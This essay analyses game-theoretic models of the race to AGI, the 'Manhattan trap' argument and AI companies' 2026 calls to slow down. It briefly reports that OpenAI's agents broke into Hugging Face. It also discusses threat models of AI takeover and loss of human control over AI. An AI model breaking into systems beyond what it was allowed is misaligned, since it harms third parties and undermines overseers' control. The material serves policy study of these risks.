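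Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is almost level with its best rival has a much stronger reason to cut corners than a team that doesn't know where it stands. The race is always safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, but it can be most dangerous either when each team knows only its own capability or when each knows every team's. With two teams, µ at 1 and e at 0.5, the risk is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if each knows both.

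In the model, teams choose their safety level only once, and precautions only slow them down. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that progress on safety has generally been intertwined with progress in AI as a whole. Training models on people's feedback, for instance, was also essential to building the first AI assistants. Where safety research also advances AI development, a careful team loses less speed than it would in the model.

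### When second place is worth something

In the Armstrong model, making second place better never makes teams less careful. Results differ in other models, depending on what competitors choose and whether their restraint can reduce the danger.

In an all-pay contest, every team pays for its own research but only the winner gets the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and each unit of research costs 0.1. A team that does x units while its rival does y wins with probability 0.6x/(1 + x + y). A team that wants the best possible chance of winning without losing money on average will do 5 units. A slightly weaker rival, with 0.5 in place of 0.6, would then lose money on any amount of research, so it stays out. A team that wanted profit would do only about 1.4 units if it had no rival, and the weaker team could then afford to enter. Caring only about victory therefore raises spending and can reduce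 the number of competitors.

Now suppose a team that falls short of AGI may still produce something valuable, which adds a 0.4x/(1 + x + y) chance of a prize worth 0.25. The stronger team now does 6 units instead of 5, and its chance of reaching AGI rises from 50 to 51 percent. The smaller prize makes failure less bad, so it attracts more investment. Whether that makes the race more dangerous depends on how teams divide the money between speed and safety, which this model doesn't include.

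The RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that can each develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to get it receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates still has a chance x of being first, where x is less than half.

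The expected net gain from accelerating against a cautious rival is therefore (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The table shows one country's payoffs when A is 10, x is 0.3 and c is 1.

| | Second place worth 0 | Second place worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5 | 8 |
| This country accelerates alone | 6 | 7.8 |
| This country holds back alone | 2 | 6.2 |
| Both accelerate | 4 | 7 |

If second place is worth nothing, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 4 each instead of the 5 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If second place is worth 6, a country does best to hold back as long as its rival does too. But if it expects its rival to accelerate, it still does better to accelerate, because the rival has already created the danger. This is a coordination game. A valuable second place can sustain restraint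 between countries that already trust each other, but it doesn't create that trust.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race lasting many rounds, in which countries earn something from ordinary AI along the way. Suppose second place is worth nothing and each country sticks to one pace until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, both countries will hold back as long as doing so earns them at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, the difference must be at least 1, about nine times as large. An agreement to hold back therefore becomes harder to keep as AGI seems closer.

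*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is more pessimistic because it models a later stage, when two projects are both ready to deploy AGI. If the AI fails, both suffer a loss D, whoever deployed it. A project that expects its rival to deploy cannot avoid this risk by waiting, so D appears in its payoffs for both leading and following, and cancels out of its decision.

For example, suppose the AI has a 50 percent chance of being safe, deployment costs 10, each project would lose 200 in a disaster, and second place is worth nothing. Each project will deploy first if the prize is worth more than 20, even though it expects a net loss unless the prize is worth more than 220. The paper calls the range from 20 to 220 the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens this region by raising the upper limit without changing the lower one.

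Giving the follower a share of the prize raises both values. With a 25 percent share, they become 40 and about 293, so the region widens. It disappears only when the follower gets about 48 percent, almost an equal split. In this model, a modest reward for second place delays deployment a little but is far from enough to make deployment safe.

Even a generous share might not restrain a project that thinks it is safer than its rival. Suppose a project thinks its own AI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40 percent chance. By its own estimate, deploying first reduces the chance of losing 200 by 10 percentage points, which is worth 20 to the project. Since deployment costs 10, it would deploy first even if AGI had no commercial value. The paper calls this motive the "saviour premium", and it is strongest in those who most fear a disaster.

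The size of the danger matters again if competitors can slow down and respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that earn profits throughout the race, so there is no single prize. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and a disaster ends both. If the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing, in which the leader pauses to let safety research catch up, is. At intermediate risk, the firms may do either, depending on what they expect of each other.

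In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues seem to disagree, but their model gives teams no chance to react. Openness can tempt a team to cut corners by showing that the race is close, but it also lets the team respond when a rival cheats. Its benefits therefore depend on whether the teams have an agreement to protect.

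In another model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms rises, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number, they keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it might as well try to win. If second place were also worth winning, this reason for racing should be weaker, because a firm that slowed down would give up less.

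More resources always speed up the race. They make it less dangerous if there are few enough firms that each still expects to benefit from AGI, and more dangerous if there are too many. UChicago News also reports that if one firm could convincingly commit to caution, its rivals should slow down too.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the haste comes from the prize. In the main example, three competing laboratories go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research, set to maximise the laboratories' combined expected gain, extends this to 69 months and lowers the risk to 4 percent. Competition for the prize accounts for about 65 percent of the difference in risk, and the rest arises because each laboratory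 ignores the harm it might do to the others. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the prize accounts for about 44 percent of the difference.

These figures are illustrative, because Gan chose the strength of the prize's pull so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The result for open research depends less on the exact numbers. If every laboratory had to publish its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, companies publish late and withhold some findings, and their papers also reach foreign rivals.

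### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating if its supporters' assumptions are true. Those supporters assume that the winner gets a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed and care most about survival.

The first danger is that a rival will attack pre-emptively, and Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons it might not. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing either. It might not know about the project, but a project of that size would be very hard to hide. Or it might think it could win the race, but then the race would be close and the leader could not count on victory.

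The state could also lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman, like Alexander, think that AI improving fast enough to be decisive would be especially hard to control. An AI that could defeat other superpowers' armed forces could probably also defeat those of the state that built it.

Even if the AI stayed under control, the few people who commanded it would have unprecedented power at home. Racing makes this worse because it rewards speed and secrecy, which leave little room for public debate or democratic checks. An American project meant to protect liberal democracy from China could therefore destroy it in the United States.

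Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back and races only because it expects others to. This is the coordination game from RAND's model. People who argue for racing usually point out that a decisive advantage makes first place worth far more than second. Katzke and Futerman add that it also makes the shared danger far greater. When x is 0.3, restraint is stable only if the shared harm is more than a fifth of the difference between first and second place. A government that is confident it can control its AI and deter an attack will think the harm is smaller than that and still want to race.

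The argument also depends on states being able to check for cheating. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and not be part of the ordinary economy. That seems doubtful today, since companies use the same chips to serve customers and to develop stronger models. Inspectors might have to monitor how companies use their data centres, which is harder than checking whether a secret project exists.

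A government could avoid part of the trap by seeking a smaller advantage. Katzke and Futerman say the United States could try to stay ahead in technology generally without racing to superintelligence. Their criticism applies to people who think the prize is decisive, and much less to those who want a stronger economy or a temporary military edge.

*Against racing to AGI* makes a broader case against racing, which does not depend on the winner gaining a decisive advantage. It describes five kinds of catastrophe: a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, deliberate misuse, a war to stop a rival, the build-up of many smaller harms, and a gradual loss of human control to AI that does what its users ask. Learning to give AI the right goals would remove only the first. If the five were independent and each had a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 23 percent.

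### Spending a lead on safety

Supporters of racing reply that a careful project that is well ahead can slow down and test its AI without losing its lead, while one that is level with a reckless rival would fall behind. On this view, a race is dangerous mainly when it is close, so the best thing a responsible project can do is get further ahead.

The Armstrong model supports this when every team knows the others' capabilities. If the leader's capability exceeds the second team's by Δ and the leader chooses safety s, the second team would have to reduce its own safety to s − Δ to overtake, which would give it an expected payoff of s − Δ. Accepting second place gives it an expected payoff of s(1 − e), so it will do that as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e and still win.

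A larger lead therefore allows the leader to be safer, but how much safer depends on what second place is worth. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8 if e is 0.25, but only 0.2 if e is 1. If rivals believe that second place is worth nothing, they will take almost any risk to overtake, and the leader has to keep its own safety low to stay ahead. The belief in a decisive prize weakens the main safety argument for having a lead.

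The leader in this model uses its whole lead for precautions because it gains nothing by finishing earlier. Real companies can also use a lead to sell a better AI model, raise money, or push further ahead in case a rival has made progress in secret. A company that withholds its best model from the public but uses it for AI research is extending its lead rather than using it for precautions, though it may look cautious.

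A lead of a few months may also be too short to reduce the risk much. In Gan's model, a year of safety research reduces the danger at every later stage by 64 percent, but three months reduces it by only 23 percent. Pausing also means living longer with the risk from the AI that already exists. Three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of the model's 18-month race, so a leader that waits for clear signs of trouble would have little time to react. One critic of Anthropic put the chance of an AI takeover at around 20 percent even if the company had a three-month lead, but thought that a lead of two or three years, spent well on safety, would reduce the risk substantially.

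American companies also lead one another by much less than they lead China, often by weeks instead of months. If Anthropic paused for four months, OpenAI or Google would probably overtake it before any Chinese company did. The United States can use its lead to work on safety only if its companies slow down together. In Gan's model, when one laboratory alone slows to the cautious pace, its rivals slow down by less.

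OpenAI did slow some of its work unilaterally. According to The Rundown AI (2026), the company announced in late August, a month after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, that it had suspended reinforcement learning and was still holding back its biggest planned reinforcement learning run. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable disaster, will not deter the race, because it leaves the winner's prize intact. OpenAI's pause is some evidence against that prediction. But the company released GPT-6 Astra within weeks, and its restraint still depends partly on its rivals, because its safety framework lets it adjust its own rules if one of them releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

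### What the companies said in 2026

AI companies spent much of 2026 arguing both for staying ahead and for slowing down. In January, Amodei published an essay that, according to Semafor, urged democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In May, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI to shape the rules that govern it. It said democracies already had a substantial lead in compute and mainly needed to avoid squandering it.

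Critics of this position point to what political scientists call the security dilemma. When one country strengthens itself for defence, its rivals often see a threat and do the same, so everyone may end up less safe. Amodei's 2024 call for democracies to seek military superiority had already given China a reason to worry. Anthropic could reply that China would compete anyway, and that a wide lead would give democracies time to be careful. But the second argument holds only if American companies use that time to be careful, and Anthropic cannot promise that its competitors will.

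By summer, the companies were talking more about slowing down. In June, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when necessary, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case a slowdown became necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

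Pachocki went further in his September essay, calling the idea of racing at all costs "absurd" once people understand the stakes. He wrote that no laboratory had made enough progress on aligning and monitoring AI to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards. The strongest argument he saw for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI.

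The essay also shows how competition can pull a company away from what its leaders think is best. Pachocki explains that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to remain at the frontier. Yet he does not think greatly accelerating AI research, especially in the short term, is the right choice for researchers collectively. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported both the company's progress and its chief scientist's hope for a slowdown.

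Amodei made his own call that month for companies to slow the development of new capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him. Some critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies. Others have long argued that if one company slows down, a rival will press ahead.

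Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that companies may want common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep pace with rivals, so their calls for regulation may not be purely public-spirited. But in the model he developed with colleagues, having fewer competitors makes the race safer, so a policy that protects established companies could also reduce the danger. Governments would still have to decide whether the added safety was worth the loss of competition.

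Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus that no single laboratory can afford to slow down alone. That could be true in a coordination game as well as in a prisoner's dilemma, but the two require different agreements. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would keep racing even if it knew that all the others had slowed down, so an agreement would need penalties. In a coordination game, each company would prefer to slow down if the others did, so an agreement would mainly need to assure it that they were. The executives' statements fit a coordination game better, but they are weak evidence because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want to persuade its rivals to slow down.

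Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Gan describes it as a voluntary commitment to four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. The audits might make development safer, but in Gan's model each company still gains as much as before by speeding up, so the accord does not slow the race.
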